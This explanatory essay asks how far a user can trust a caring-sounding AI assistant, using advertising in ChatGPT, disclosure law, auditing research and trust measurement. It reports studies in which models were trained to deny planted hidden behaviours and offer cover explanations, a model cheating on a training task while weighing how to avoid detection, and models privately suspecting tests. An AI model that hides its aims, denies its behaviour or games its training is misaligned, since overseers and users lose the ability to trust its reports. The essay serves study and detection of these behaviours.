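In these experiments, researchers wrote the sponsors' instructions. Real assistants now carry ads too, but the largest advertising programme works differently. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published on 21 October, reports that the ads had reached 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained in January that many people want to use a lot of AI without paying for it, according to Search Engine Journal.

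OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that each ad is labeled and separate from the answer. Only adults on the free plan or Go, a cheap paid plan, see ads. People on the free plan can opt out in exchange for fewer daily messages. OpenAI chooses ads based on the conversation's topic and may also use past chats and earlier reactions to ads. Advertisers don't see the conversations and receive only totals, such as the number of clicks.

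In February, OpenAI said it would put the most relevant ad first. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that by October, OpenAI was using a specially built language model to infer what users wanted over several turns of conversation, and was running auctions among advertisers. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or for results such as sales. OpenAI therefore earns more when it can tell from a conversation what someone is ready to buy.

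Maria's conversation would be a difficult case for these rules. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists looking for a job among the uses of ChatGPT where an ad might be useful, but the company keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as mental health. Maria is talking about both when she writes late in the evening about losing her job, so whether she sees an ad depends on how OpenAI's software classifies her.

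The book experiment suggests that keeping ads outside the answer protects users, since position alone had far less effect there than persuasion. A newer product weakens that protection. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, chatbots that a business sponsors and that users can talk to after clicking an ad. Users choose to open them and can know who the sponsor is, but more than half of the people in the book experiment followed a persuasive chatbot even after the researchers had warned them.

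According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), Google places ads above, below and, in some countries, within the AI summaries in its search results, and Microsoft shows ads in Copilot. Meta's official documents don't describe paid placement in its assistant's replies, but Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. So an assistant can serve advertisers without recommending anything. If Maria told such an assistant about her dismissal, she might see ads related to it on Facebook the next day.

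The same paper found no publicly documented system that auctions space in the text of its answers. This doesn't rule out secret arrangements, which would not appear in public documents, but there is no good evidence that the major assistants currently sell their recommendations this way.

### What companies have to disclose

American law already prohibits some hidden sponsorship. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive commercial practices, and Wu and colleagues point out that these include presenting a ranking as objective when companies have paid for their places in it. An assistant that recommended a sponsored course to Maria as simply the best could break this law.

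In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement, how they use what people tell their chatbots, and what they disclose to users and parents about the risks. The orders don't require the companies to tell users anything new.

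California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. If a reasonable person might mistake a chatbot for a human, its operator must make clear that the chatbot is artificial. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. Operators must publish their procedures for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. But the law doesn't make them disclose what they reward in training or how they profit from longer conversations.

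A notice that the chatbot is a machine corrects users who think it is human, but it may falsely reassure those who think machines want nothing. People already accept bad offers more readily from an AI than from a person. Maria never thought her assistant was human, so it would help her more to know that the company earns money when she upgrades.

The European Union's AI Act goes beyond disclosure. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whose purpose or effect is to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It separately bans exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation, possibly including someone newly out of work. Disclosing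 a banned practice would not make it legal. The act's disclosure rule, like California's, mainly requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

The requirement of significant harm excludes many cases. An assistant that talked Maria into a ruinous loan might well meet it, but one that delayed her bedtime by a few minutes every night probably would not.

### The companies' case

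Companies argue that exploiting users would be bad for business. OpenAI describes the trust people place in ChatGPT as its "North Star". Users can move to a rival, journalists and researchers test the products, and critics can hold a company to its published rules. In the United States, the FTC can also treat a broken public promise as deception.

At the end of August 2026, ads in ChatGPT were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, and more than a billion people used ChatGPT every week. That is roughly a dollar per user per year, whereas a Go subscriber in the United States pays $96 a year. These figures give some support to the argument that OpenAI would be foolish to risk losing subscribers by letting advertisers influence its answers. That could change, since the company reached this level of ad revenue in less than 200 days and is still expanding.

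People also appear to punish manipulation when they recognise it. After the book experiment, the researchers told participants which books it had promoted. The share who wanted to keep their book instead of the dollar then fell by about 5 percentage points among those a chatbot had tried to persuade, and hardly changed among those who had used the search page. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,137 people read a single farewell exchange and rate how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the chatbot begged the user to stay, and 74 after it described grabbing the user's arm.

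But the rating was only 43 when the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say, the tactic that had kept people longest. Participants found that reply more manipulative than the neutral one, but it didn't make them want to leave the app. A company worried about its reputation may therefore learn to avoid clinginess and use curiosity instead. Competition has the same weakness, because although Grok and Claude differed widely in how often they recommended the overpriced flight, a traveller who never learns about the cheaper one has no reason to switch assistants.

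OpenAI reported in March that its ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, and in August that these measures remained strong. One would expect these results if the ads didn't influence the answers, but also if they did and nobody had noticed, as most people failed to notice in the book experiment. Trust ratings can show whether ads annoy people, but they are poor evidence that the answers are honest.

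OpenAI could also keep its promise about ads and still have a commercial reason to change the answers. Even if advertisers never influenced a reply, longer conversations would give the company more chances to show ads. Its staff would then have a reason to prefer a version of the model that asked Maria one more question at midnight. OpenAI has separately promised not to pursue time on the site that does users no good. Maria would have to rely on that promise, and she would see no "Sponsored" label beside the question if the company broke it.

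## What counts as evidence about an assistant's aims?

If no label explains why the assistant asked Maria one more question, she has to judge from what it writes, what it recommends and how it reacts when she tries to leave. She can't see the system message, the training records or the model's internal activity. The assistant's sympathy is among the weakest evidence she has, though it is probably what she notices first.

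### When is "I'm sorry" sincere?

Searle, who argued that a machine's malice could not be real, proposed in 1969 that many of the things people say express a state of mind, and that a speaker is sincere if he is in that state. A man who says it is raining is sincere if he believes it, even if he has mistaken the sound of a neighbour's sprinkler for rain.

Course notes from Hong Kong Polytechnic University set out Searle's rules for apologies. The speaker expresses regret for something he did and believes it was bad for the hearer. The sincerity condition is that he actually regrets it. According to the notes, people often say sorry in ways these rules don't cover, for example when apologising for their children or for something beyond their control.

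Maria's assistant didn't fire her, so its "I'm so sorry" isn't an apology in Searle's sense either. It is closer to a condolence, and the obvious sincerity condition for a condolence is that the speaker feels some sorrow about what happened. An assistant that feels nothing can't meet this condition.

A speaker can express a feeling she doesn't have without any ulterior purpose. A hotel receptionist who tells her fortieth guest of the day that she is sorry about his delayed flight may feel nothing and want only to check him in. A speaker can also have a hidden motive while expressing a real feeling. A financial adviser may truly grieve for a client's late husband, then sell the client the wrong pension for an undisclosed commission.

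If the condition required only a functional emotion, Claude might meet it, since its "loving" vector becomes active before a comforting reply. But Maria would still not know what the reply was meant to achieve.

### Signals that are hard to fake

Sympathy is still useful evidence among people, and the economist Robert Frank offered an explanation in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). He began with situations in which people who only calculate their own advantage do badly. In one example, a man owns a $200 briefcase and would lose $300 in earnings by taking a thief to court. A thief who thinks the owner is coldly rational can steal the briefcase safely. But if the owner is visibly the type to get angry and go to court anyway, the thief will leave it alone. Guilt can help in a similar way, because people want a business partner who would feel too bad to cheat them even when she could get away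 with it.

These emotions help their owners only if other people can recognise them. If anyone could easily imitate the signs of an honest character, cheats would do so, and the signs would soon mean nothing. Frank answers that many signs of emotion are hard to produce at will, such as a blush or the movement of certain facial muscles. He compares them to a toad's croak. A small toad can't croak as deeply as a large one, so a rival can judge its size in the dark. Some people are good at faking emotion, but imperfect signs can still be informative.

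An assistant's written sympathy is easier to fake than a blush. The words "I'm so sorry" are about equally easy to produce whatever the assistant's aim is, and a company can get more of them by adding a sentence to the system message. The cheating experiments showed that a model's text can read as calm while a "desperate" vector is pushing the model toward a shortcut. A developer could also train a synthetic voice to tremble for any customer.

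Frank's principle also applies to signals unrelated to emotion. A signal is believable if someone with the wrong aims would lose by sending it. A company that wants to sell upgrades loses money whenever its assistant tells a customer that she doesn't need one, so this advice is better evidence of the assistant's aims than kindness is. It isn't proof, because a company can give up a small sale to win trust for a larger one, as when a mechanic waives a £5 charge and then recommends a new gearbox.

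### How much should Maria change her mind?

An example with invented numbers shows how different the two signals are. Suppose Maria thinks there is a 10 percent chance her assistant is steering her toward purchases for the company's benefit. Suppose also that 98 percent of steering assistants and 95 percent of honest ones would express sympathy for someone in her position.

Out of 1,000 assistants, 100 would be steering her and 900 would be honest. Of these, 98 of the steering assistants and 855 of the honest ones would express sympathy. The chance that a sympathetic assistant is steering her is therefore 98 out of 953, or 10.3 percent, almost the same as the 10 percent chance before it expressed sympathy.

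Now suppose the assistant recommends a free option that costs the company a sale, such as a public job centre instead of the paid plan. If 20 percent of steering assistants and 80 percent of honest ones would do this, the recommendation would come from 20 of the 100 steering assistants and 720 of the 900 honest ones. The chance that the assistant is steering falls from 10 percent to 20 out of 740, or 2.7 percent.

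| What Maria sees | Steering assistants that do this | Honest assistants that do this | Chance of steering afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | 98% | 95% | 10.3% |
| No sympathy | 2% | 5% | 4.3% |
| Recommends the free option | 20% | 80% | 2.7% |
| Doesn't recommend it | 80% | 20% | 30.8% |

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two middle columns. Honest assistants nearly always express sympathy, but so do the others, so a sympathetic reply gives her almost no evidence about which kind she has. She would learn more from a cold reply, but she would rarely get one.

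The free recommendation is good evidence only about whether the assistant is trying to make sales. An assistant that only wanted to prolong the conversation might recommend the job centre as often as an honest one and then ask a string of questions about it. The recommendation would then leave Maria's estimate at 10 percent. The evidence would also become weaker if companies learned that customers relied on it. If steering assistants recommended free options 60 percent of the time to seem honest, the chance of steering would fall only to 7.7 percent.

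### What is a denial worth?

When Maria said that the assistant seemed keen on the paid plan, it answered that it was only a program, had no feelings and wanted nothing from her. Even if it has no feelings, she can't infer from that what the company instructed it to do. Its claim to want nothing from her is more relevant, but it helps only if assistants that steer users toward a paid plan would say this less often than honest ones.

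Developers can influence what models say about themselves, whether the model denies having feelings or hints at them. In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, the science writer James Gleick describes how the biologist Richard Dawkins asked Claude what it was like to be Claude. Claude replied that it didn't know whether it had an inner life, but that the conversation had felt "genuinely engaging". After showing it a novel he was writing, Dawkins decided that Claude was conscious.

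Gleick considers this a delusion, and points out that the philosophical paper Dawkins alluded to was no doubt in the model's training text. But a flat denial would be no better as evidence, because a developer can train that too. Gleick's subheading includes the stronger claim that the chatbot "is lying to you". A lie requires a speaker who believes something different, and an unreliable report isn't evidence of such a belief.

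For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave language models various concerning behaviours so that other researchers could practise finding them. Many of the models readily confessed when asked, which made the exercise too easy, so the team trained them to deny the behaviours. An automated questioner extracted confessions, and another model rewrote the answers to remove anything revealing. After training on the rewritten answers, the models confessed far less often but kept the behaviours. The training worked better when it also penalised the original confessions.

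Some of the training examples came from a model told to offer believable alternative explanations if a user noticed a pattern. An assistant trained this way might tell Maria that it asked about her family because talking often helps people sleep.

Even a confession can be unreliable. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered models' activations in a direction associated with honesty, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have. If Maria pressed her assistant until it confessed to manipulating her, it might only have given her an answer that pleased her.

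### Teaching a model to confess

Training can also make a model's answers about itself more reliable. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 examples based on 385 school-level questions on 12 subjects. In each example, the model answered a question and was then asked whether its answer was true. Its first answer was correct in half of the examples and wrong in the other half, but it always answered the second question honestly. None of the examples mentioned hidden objectives.

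The researchers then gave the model a secret objective in its system message, along with an ordinary task and an instruction to keep the secret. In one case, it had to book flights for conference visitors, but only with American Airlines, which was far more expensive. In another, it acted as a tutor while trying to get the student's email address. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

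When questioned, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. The retrained model almost always admitted its hidden objective, and it almost never claimed to have one when it had none. Li and colleagues summarise this with an F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives that the questioning found with the share of admissions that were correct. The score rose from 0 to 0.98 out of a possible 1. Further questions recovered between 28 and 100 percent of the details from the retrained model, depending on the task, and none from the original.

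Questioning worked best when the researchers began with a multiple-choice question and then asked for more detail. When they asked openly what the secret objective was, the model more often denied having one or refused to answer. Questions about whether it had done anything harmful also worked less well, partly because an overpriced flight is bad for the customer without being obviously harmful.

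In a harder version, the researchers gave the model an innocent objective to cite if it accidentally revealed that it had a second one. In three of the four tasks, the model still disclosed as much of its real objective as it had before.

This is encouraging evidence for cases like the line about the paid plan, which is also a secret in a system message. But the training did not make the model less likely to carry out its secret objective, and a confession after the sale would not help Maria much. The company that wrote the line would also have little reason to train its assistant to reveal it. An outside auditor with permission to retrain a copy of the model could train that copy to reveal the line. Using a separate copy would be sensible anyway, because this method also trains the model to make factual mistakes.

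GPT-4.1 could read its secret objective in the system message and only had to repeat it, so the experiment didn't test aims that a model had learned in training. A model with a learned aim might have no description of it to repeat, much as people often can't hear their own accents.

### Searching for planted motives

Auditors can investigate an assistant's aims without relying on asking it. Researchers practise audits on models with a planted aim or behaviour, so they can check whether the auditors found it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a planted objective and didn't tell them what it was. Three of the teams found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

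The model was a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. It had learned to do whatever it believed would score well with the flawed models that rate replies in training, and this single objective produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. The auditors therefore had to find both the habits and the connection between them.

That exercise needed four teams of people for a single model, and the same teams could not repeat it once they knew the answer. AuditBench instead uses an AI investigator and 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues made these models from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each. The behaviours included flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a tendency to invent citations. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on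 invented documents that described the behaviour. They also used two kinds of training to teach the models not to confess.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could hold any number of conversations until it had written 25,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and then had to make ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each set of tools.

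| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Also, replies with the model's activations altered toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Also, summaries of standard test conversations | 30.9% |
| Also, many replies whose opening words were supplied | 51.6% |
| Also, many user messages written by the model itself | 53.2% |
| Also, many continuations of raw text | 58.0% |

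The three best tools all make the model write something other than a normal reply. For example, a model that has learned to guard its answers as an assistant may be less guarded when it continues a stray text or writes the user's side of a conversation. For each tool, a second model wrote many varied prompts. Without this help, the investigator often forgot to use the tools or used them badly, and did no better than with conversation alone.

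More evidence could also make the investigator perform worse. The altered models' false confessions led it to look for problems that did not exist. When it had the summaries, it talked to the model about a third as often and spent much of that time on ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself.

The averages don't show how much results differed between models. Continuing raw text worked best on models trained on documents, where it found the behaviour more than 80 percent of the time. On models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confession, the tools averaged 22.2 percent, and none beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. These differences matter because nobody knows which of these models a real assistant with a hidden aim would resemble.

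### A model that seeks attachment

One of the planted behaviours, which Sheshadri and colleagues call "Emotional Bond", is close to what Maria might fear. They describe a model that secretly wants the user to become attached and steers conversations toward an emotional connection. After the training against confession, these models rarely admitted to the behaviour. The investigator still found it reliably through ordinary conversation alone, because it showed in the models' replies.

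A model that tries to build attachment has to act in ways that build it, such as turning a practical question into a personal one, and an investigator can look for that behavior. Looking for behavior also worked for flattery and self-promotion, while asking about the motive failed.

Other behaviours were harder to find because they appeared only in some circumstances. One set of models gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this in conversation, since it had no reason to claim to work there. When the investigator could make the models write user messages, they invented users from Anthropic. This clue led the investigator to the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on the models with the weaker training against confession.

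Models that deferred to users even when the users were wrong also often escaped notice. The investigator identified them in only 17 of 64 attempts through conversation alone, compared with 41 of 64 when it had the summaries of longer test conversations. An auditor has to make a mistake, and perhaps insist on it, before this kind of sycophancy appears. Maria might do that when she insists she has missed the deadline to challenge her dismissal, but she wouldn't know she was running a test.

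The success with "Emotional Bond" doesn't show whether the models had an aim or only a habit. An auditor could test this by playing a user who dislikes personal questions and seeing whether the model tries another way to get closer.

### Why one conversation is not enough

Maria can have the same kind of conversation as the investigator, but she is in a worse position to interpret it. The investigator knew there was something to find. It could start again repeatedly, pretend to be different people and add its own system messages. Maria has one conversation, late at night, about something that has upset her. She also came for help, and would have to interrupt the conversation to test the assistant.

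A single kind reply or extra question is also weak evidence, because too many explanations fit it. Suppose that when a user says goodnight, an assistant that seeks attachment asks another question in 60 percent of conversations, and an ordinary assistant does so in 30 percent. If Maria starts with a 10 percent suspicion that the assistant seeks attachment, one such question raises it to about 18 percent. If an auditor starts with the same suspicion and gets the question in 12 of 20 separate conversations, it rises to about 84 percent. These numbers are also invented, but they show how weak evidence can add up when someone collects enough of it.

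An auditor can also change one detail at a time. She could write as Maria with the paid plan, then as Maria without it, and compare how often the assistant tries to keep her talking. If the assistant asked extra questions only when Maria hadn't paid, that would suggest the questions were meant to sell the plan. A real user can try a limited version of this test by starting a new conversation and describing her situation as a friend's. But the assistant may remember her from earlier conversations, and differences between a few replies may be due to chance.

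Maria can check the assistant's advice against the facts. If it says that the job centre has a three-month waiting list, she can call and ask. A false answer wouldn't prove a hidden motive, because models also make mistakes. But if the mistakes repeatedly favoured the paid plan, that would be better evidence of a hidden motive than anything in the assistant's tone.

### How realistic are planted motives?

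The AuditBench results don't show how often auditors would find a motive that developed by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be too easy to audit, because they trained a specific behaviour into each one in a short, separate round. Such training changes a small part of the model in ways researchers can often interpret. An aim that developed gradually during ordinary post-training might be spread more widely and leave fewer traces.

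Planting a behaviour can also leave accidental clues. In an early version of AuditBench, some models continued past the end of their replies and wrote an imaginary answer from the user. An auditor could have recognised many of the tampered models by this symptom, which was unrelated to the planted behaviour. The researchers traced it to an error in the training data, corrected the error, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

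In other ways, the planted models may be too hard a test. The researchers trained them to resist questioning, but a developer that had encouraged flattery by accident would have no reason to train its model to deny it. Users noticed flattery in the withdrawn version of GPT-4o without special tools. The investigator was also a small model, and a more capable one might have done better.

The scoring was generous because the investigator had ten guesses and needed only one to be right. In a real audit, a team could pursue a problem that didn't exist after each wrong guess, and it would have no answer key to check its guesses against. If the team found nothing, it wouldn't know whether the model had no hidden aim or the team had missed it.

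An audit of a model can miss motives that lie outside the model. An auditor who tests the assistant without the company's system message can't find the line about the paid plan, and may need the company's records to learn why the assistant asks so many questions.

### Reading a model's internal activity

So far, the evidence has come mostly from what models write, including their written reasoning, which developers often monitor for signs of trouble. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic is worried about relying on written reasoning because more of models' thinking may go unwritten as they become more capable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

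The alternative is to look at the model's activations, the lists of numbers it calculates as it processes text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to turn them into sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy is trained to reconstruct the original numbers from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, on the assumption that they must contain much of the information in the activation.

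In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a line of verse ending in "grab it". Before the model began the next line, a description generated from its activations already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse instead, converted it back into numbers and used the difference to alter the model's activations. About half the time, the new line no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The description had therefore captured something that influenced what the model wrote next.

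The method has also revealed things that models didn't write down. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, the descriptions suggested that it suspected it was being tested 16 percent of the time, although it never said so. In real conversations, the figure was below 1 percent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't check these suspicions directly, but they found fewer signs of them when they made the test material more realistic, as one would expect if the descriptions were detecting something real.

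Anthropic also tried the method on the model with the chocolate recipes, in which researchers had planted an underlying motive. Without access to the training data, an automated auditor that used the descriptions found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent when it had only other tools. This is a real improvement on a hard task, because the auditor had to explain dozens of behaviours, not just notice one, but it still failed in at least 85 percent of attempts.

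The descriptions can be wrong. In the rabbit example, one included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the poem. Anyone can catch this kind of mistake by checking the text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is harder to detect. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. Describing every activation in a long conversation would also take too much computation for routine use.

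Simpler tools can detect one thing at a time. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that the company found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built detectors that recognise it in real time. Such a detector needs a known target, so one for reward hacking might not react to an assistant trying to make Maria attached to it.

Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, has turned from trying to explain them completely to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic already bases some monitoring of its production models on tools that translate their internal activity into text, but Lindsey says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main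 safeguard.

People outside these companies can use such tools only on models whose internal numbers they can access. Anthropic has published its code and trained versions of the tool for several open models, so independent researchers can examine those models. If Maria's assistant runs on a closed model, she depends on its developer, or an auditor the developer has given access, to examine it and report the findings honestly.

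## How could trust in caring-sounding assistants be measured?

Maria has to decide tonight how far to trust her assistant, even if nobody ever audits it. To find out whether people like her decide well, researchers need to know how much people trust an assistant and how much trust it deserves. For example, Kadambi and colleagues measured how a chatbot's warmth affects trust. They didn't instruct any of their chatbots to mislead people, so their results can't show whether the extra trust was a mistake.

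### What is well-calibrated trust?

The idea of trust calibration comes from research on machines such as autopilots. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Calibration is how closely this trust matches what the machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill workers made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

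Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how much a person's trust changes when the machine's capability changes. Someone who rates their trust in every assistant at 6 out of 10 might be right on average, but would trust a dishonest assistant as much as an honest one.

Unlike a navigation system, an assistant may give advice in order to earn a commission, so people have to judge what its advice is for as well as whether it is reliable. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who studied trust at work, distinguish ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular area. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. In their example, an employee confides a mistake to a manager who is highly able and honest but has no attachment to the employee. The manager may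 then use the information in whatever way helps the company most.

An assistant may not want anything, so researchers have to adapt the definition of benevolence. They can ask whether people expect the assistant's advice to serve them even when other advice would earn the company more. To measure integrity, researchers can ask whether people expect the assistant to follow rules that people would accept, such as revealing who paid for a recommendation.

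Research on trust in AI doesn't consistently separate a system's performance from its morality, Everett, Claessens and colleagues report in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (2026). One widely used questionnaire includes both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" on the same scale. Someone who thinks an assistant is clever but sly could therefore get the same score as someone who thinks it is kind but incompetent. Other tests, such as the quiz about countries' populations, measure almost nothing except ability. Everett and colleagues think focusing on performance made sense for early AI systems with limited functions, but not for the social systems people use now.

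### What does each measure miss?

Questionnaires are cheap and let researchers ask separately about an assistant's ability, benevolence and integrity. But people's answers don't always match their behaviour. Everett and colleagues describe a study across several cultures in which people said they trusted AI less than humans for moral advice, but changed their judgements about as much after advice from either. By contrast, Colombatto and colleagues found that people who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT reported more trust in it but didn't take more of its advice.

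Researchers can record whether people follow an assistant's advice. This shows how much the assistant influences people in practice, but people may follow advice for reasons other than trust, such as being in a hurry or having already planned to do the same thing. Lee and See therefore treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that also depends on factors such as workload and self-confidence.

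Personal disclosure is another possible measure, because people usually confide in those they trust. But people who confide in a chatbot may only trust it not to judge them. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, suggest that people share more in text chats partly because they see no face that might show disapproval. Someone who tells an assistant about his debts may have no opinion about what the company will do with the information.

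Measuring trust by what people spend has the advantage that they lose money if they choose badly. But Salvi and colleagues found that this measure can miss steering altogether. Their persuasive chatbot led far more people to sponsored books, yet between 30 and 39 percent of participants kept their chosen book instead of taking a dollar, with no reliable difference between the groups. The chatbot changed which book people wanted without changing how much they wanted one. The amount offered also matters, since almost everyone in a pilot study took the cash when it was two dollars.

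Finally, researchers can ask people for a probability, such as the chance that an assistant is steering them toward a product. If the researchers know the truth, they can score the answers with the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of judgements, p is the stated probability of steering, and o is 1 if the assistant was steering and 0 if it wasn't. The symbol Σ means adding up the squared differences for all the judgements. A perfect score is 0, and the worst possible score is 1. Suppose that half of the assistants in a test are steering people:

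| Stated chance of steering | Score for honest assistants | Score for steering assistants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% for honest ones, 60% for steering ones | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.125 |

Someone who trusts every assistant does worse here than someone who admits to having no idea. People also have no reason to exaggerate. Someone who thinks the chance is 30 percent can expect a score of 0.21 for saying so and a worse score of 0.25 for saying 10 percent.

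Asking people how likely it is that their assistant is steering them can make them suspicious. Maria may never have considered the possibility until a researcher asks about it. Researchers should therefore ask for probabilities last, after recording what people did.

### Trusting more or judging better?

If sympathy changes how often people trust an assistant, it may have made them more willing to trust any assistant, or better or worse at telling which ones deserve trust. Psychologists separate these effects with signal detection theory, which they also use to study tasks such as spotting a faint dot on a radar screen.

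Suppose people talk to assistants, some of them honest and some secretly steering, and say whether they trust each one. The hit rate is the share of honest assistants that people trust. The false-alarm rate is the share of steering assistants that they trust. The figures in this example are invented:

| Assistant's tone | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
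| Sympathetic | 85% | 65% | 0.65 | −0.71 |

The quantity d′ (pronounced "d prime") measures how well people tell the two kinds of assistant apart. The criterion measures how much evidence of honesty they require before they trust one. The formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50 percent, positive for higher percentages and negative for lower ones. For the neutral tone, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(40%) is −0.25. Using the unrounded values, the difference between them is 0.78 and minus half their sum is −0.14.

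If people were only guessing, d′ would be 0. A criterion of 0 means that people have no general leaning toward trust or distrust, and a negative criterion means that they lean toward trust. In the example, sympathy lowers the criterion from −0.14 to −0.71 and d′ from 0.78 to 0.65. Sympathy therefore mostly makes people readier to trust, and makes them slightly worse at telling honest assistants from steering ones.

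Whether this harms people depends on how common steering is and how badly it affects them. If half of all assistants steer their users, people judge 65 percent of neutral assistants correctly and 60 percent of sympathetic ones. If only one in ten does, those figures rise to 69 and 80 percent, because most of the assistants that gain extra trust don't steer. A company could then truthfully report that its warm tone had made users' judgements more accurate, even though the share of steering assistants that people trusted had risen from 40 to 65 percent.

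### An experiment with a known answer

To get real figures like these, researchers could set up the steering themselves. In one possible design, each participant describes a minor frustration, such as a bad night's sleep or an argument about the washing-up, and an assistant helps them choose one of three short self-help guides. All three guides are harmless and of similar quality. The researchers pick one at random, and an invented company earns a commission on it.

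An honest assistant doesn't know which guide earns the commission and recommends the one that best fits the problem. A steering assistant has secret instructions to promote the guide that earns the commission. The honest assistant will sometimes recommend that guide too, so participants can't identify a steering assistant from the recommendation alone.

Half of the assistants sound sympathetic and half sound neutral. A warmer tone could also change the advice. When researchers trained models on warm replies, the models made more mistakes. To keep the advice the same, one model should write it and another should add or remove the sympathetic phrases. People who don't know the study's purpose can then check a sample of the replies for differences other than tone.

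Before the conversation, each participant reads one of three notices of about the same length.

| Notice | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | How to use the chat window | Comparison |
| Company's interest | The company earns a commission on one guide, which the notice names | To see whether disclosure helps people recognise steering or only makes them suspicious of every assistant |
| No feelings | According to its developers, the assistant is a program without feelings | To see whether people infer that it has no hidden motive |

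The last notice tests whether people infer that an assistant without feelings has no hidden motives. Participants read only that the assistant has no feelings, whereas one group in the earlier experiment on beliefs about a mental health chatbot read that the chatbot had no motives. If participants make the inference, more of them will trust a steering assistant after this notice than after the neutral one. The notice could also lower trust, since some people distrust software because it can't feel emotions.

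If the notice changes nothing, that may be because most people already believed it. The researchers should ask everyone at the end how likely they think it is that the assistant feels anything. They could then compare people who were sure it feels nothing with people who had doubts, though this would be weaker evidence because the two groups might differ in other ways.

Before the conversation, participants say which guide they prefer. Afterwards, they can spend a dollar on any of the guides or keep the money, so researchers can measure both whether they take advice and whether they spend. Participants then see an optional form for saving personal details for a future conversation. The researchers record which boxes people are willing to fill in, but don't collect the details.

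Next, participants rate the ability, benevolence and integrity of the assistant and, separately, of the company. They also answer yes or no to whether they trust the assistant to have put their interests first, and these answers are used to calculate the hit and false-alarm rates. They learn only afterward that some assistants had secret instructions, and then estimate the chance that theirs was one of them. They receive a small bonus based on the Brier score of this estimate.

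The experiment would have 12 groups, one for each combination of two tones, two kinds of assistant and three notices. With 200 people per group, it would need 2,400 participants, each talking to one assistant. If about half of people trust a steering assistant, this sample size would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in trust between the no-feelings notice and the neutral one, at the usual 5 percent significance level.

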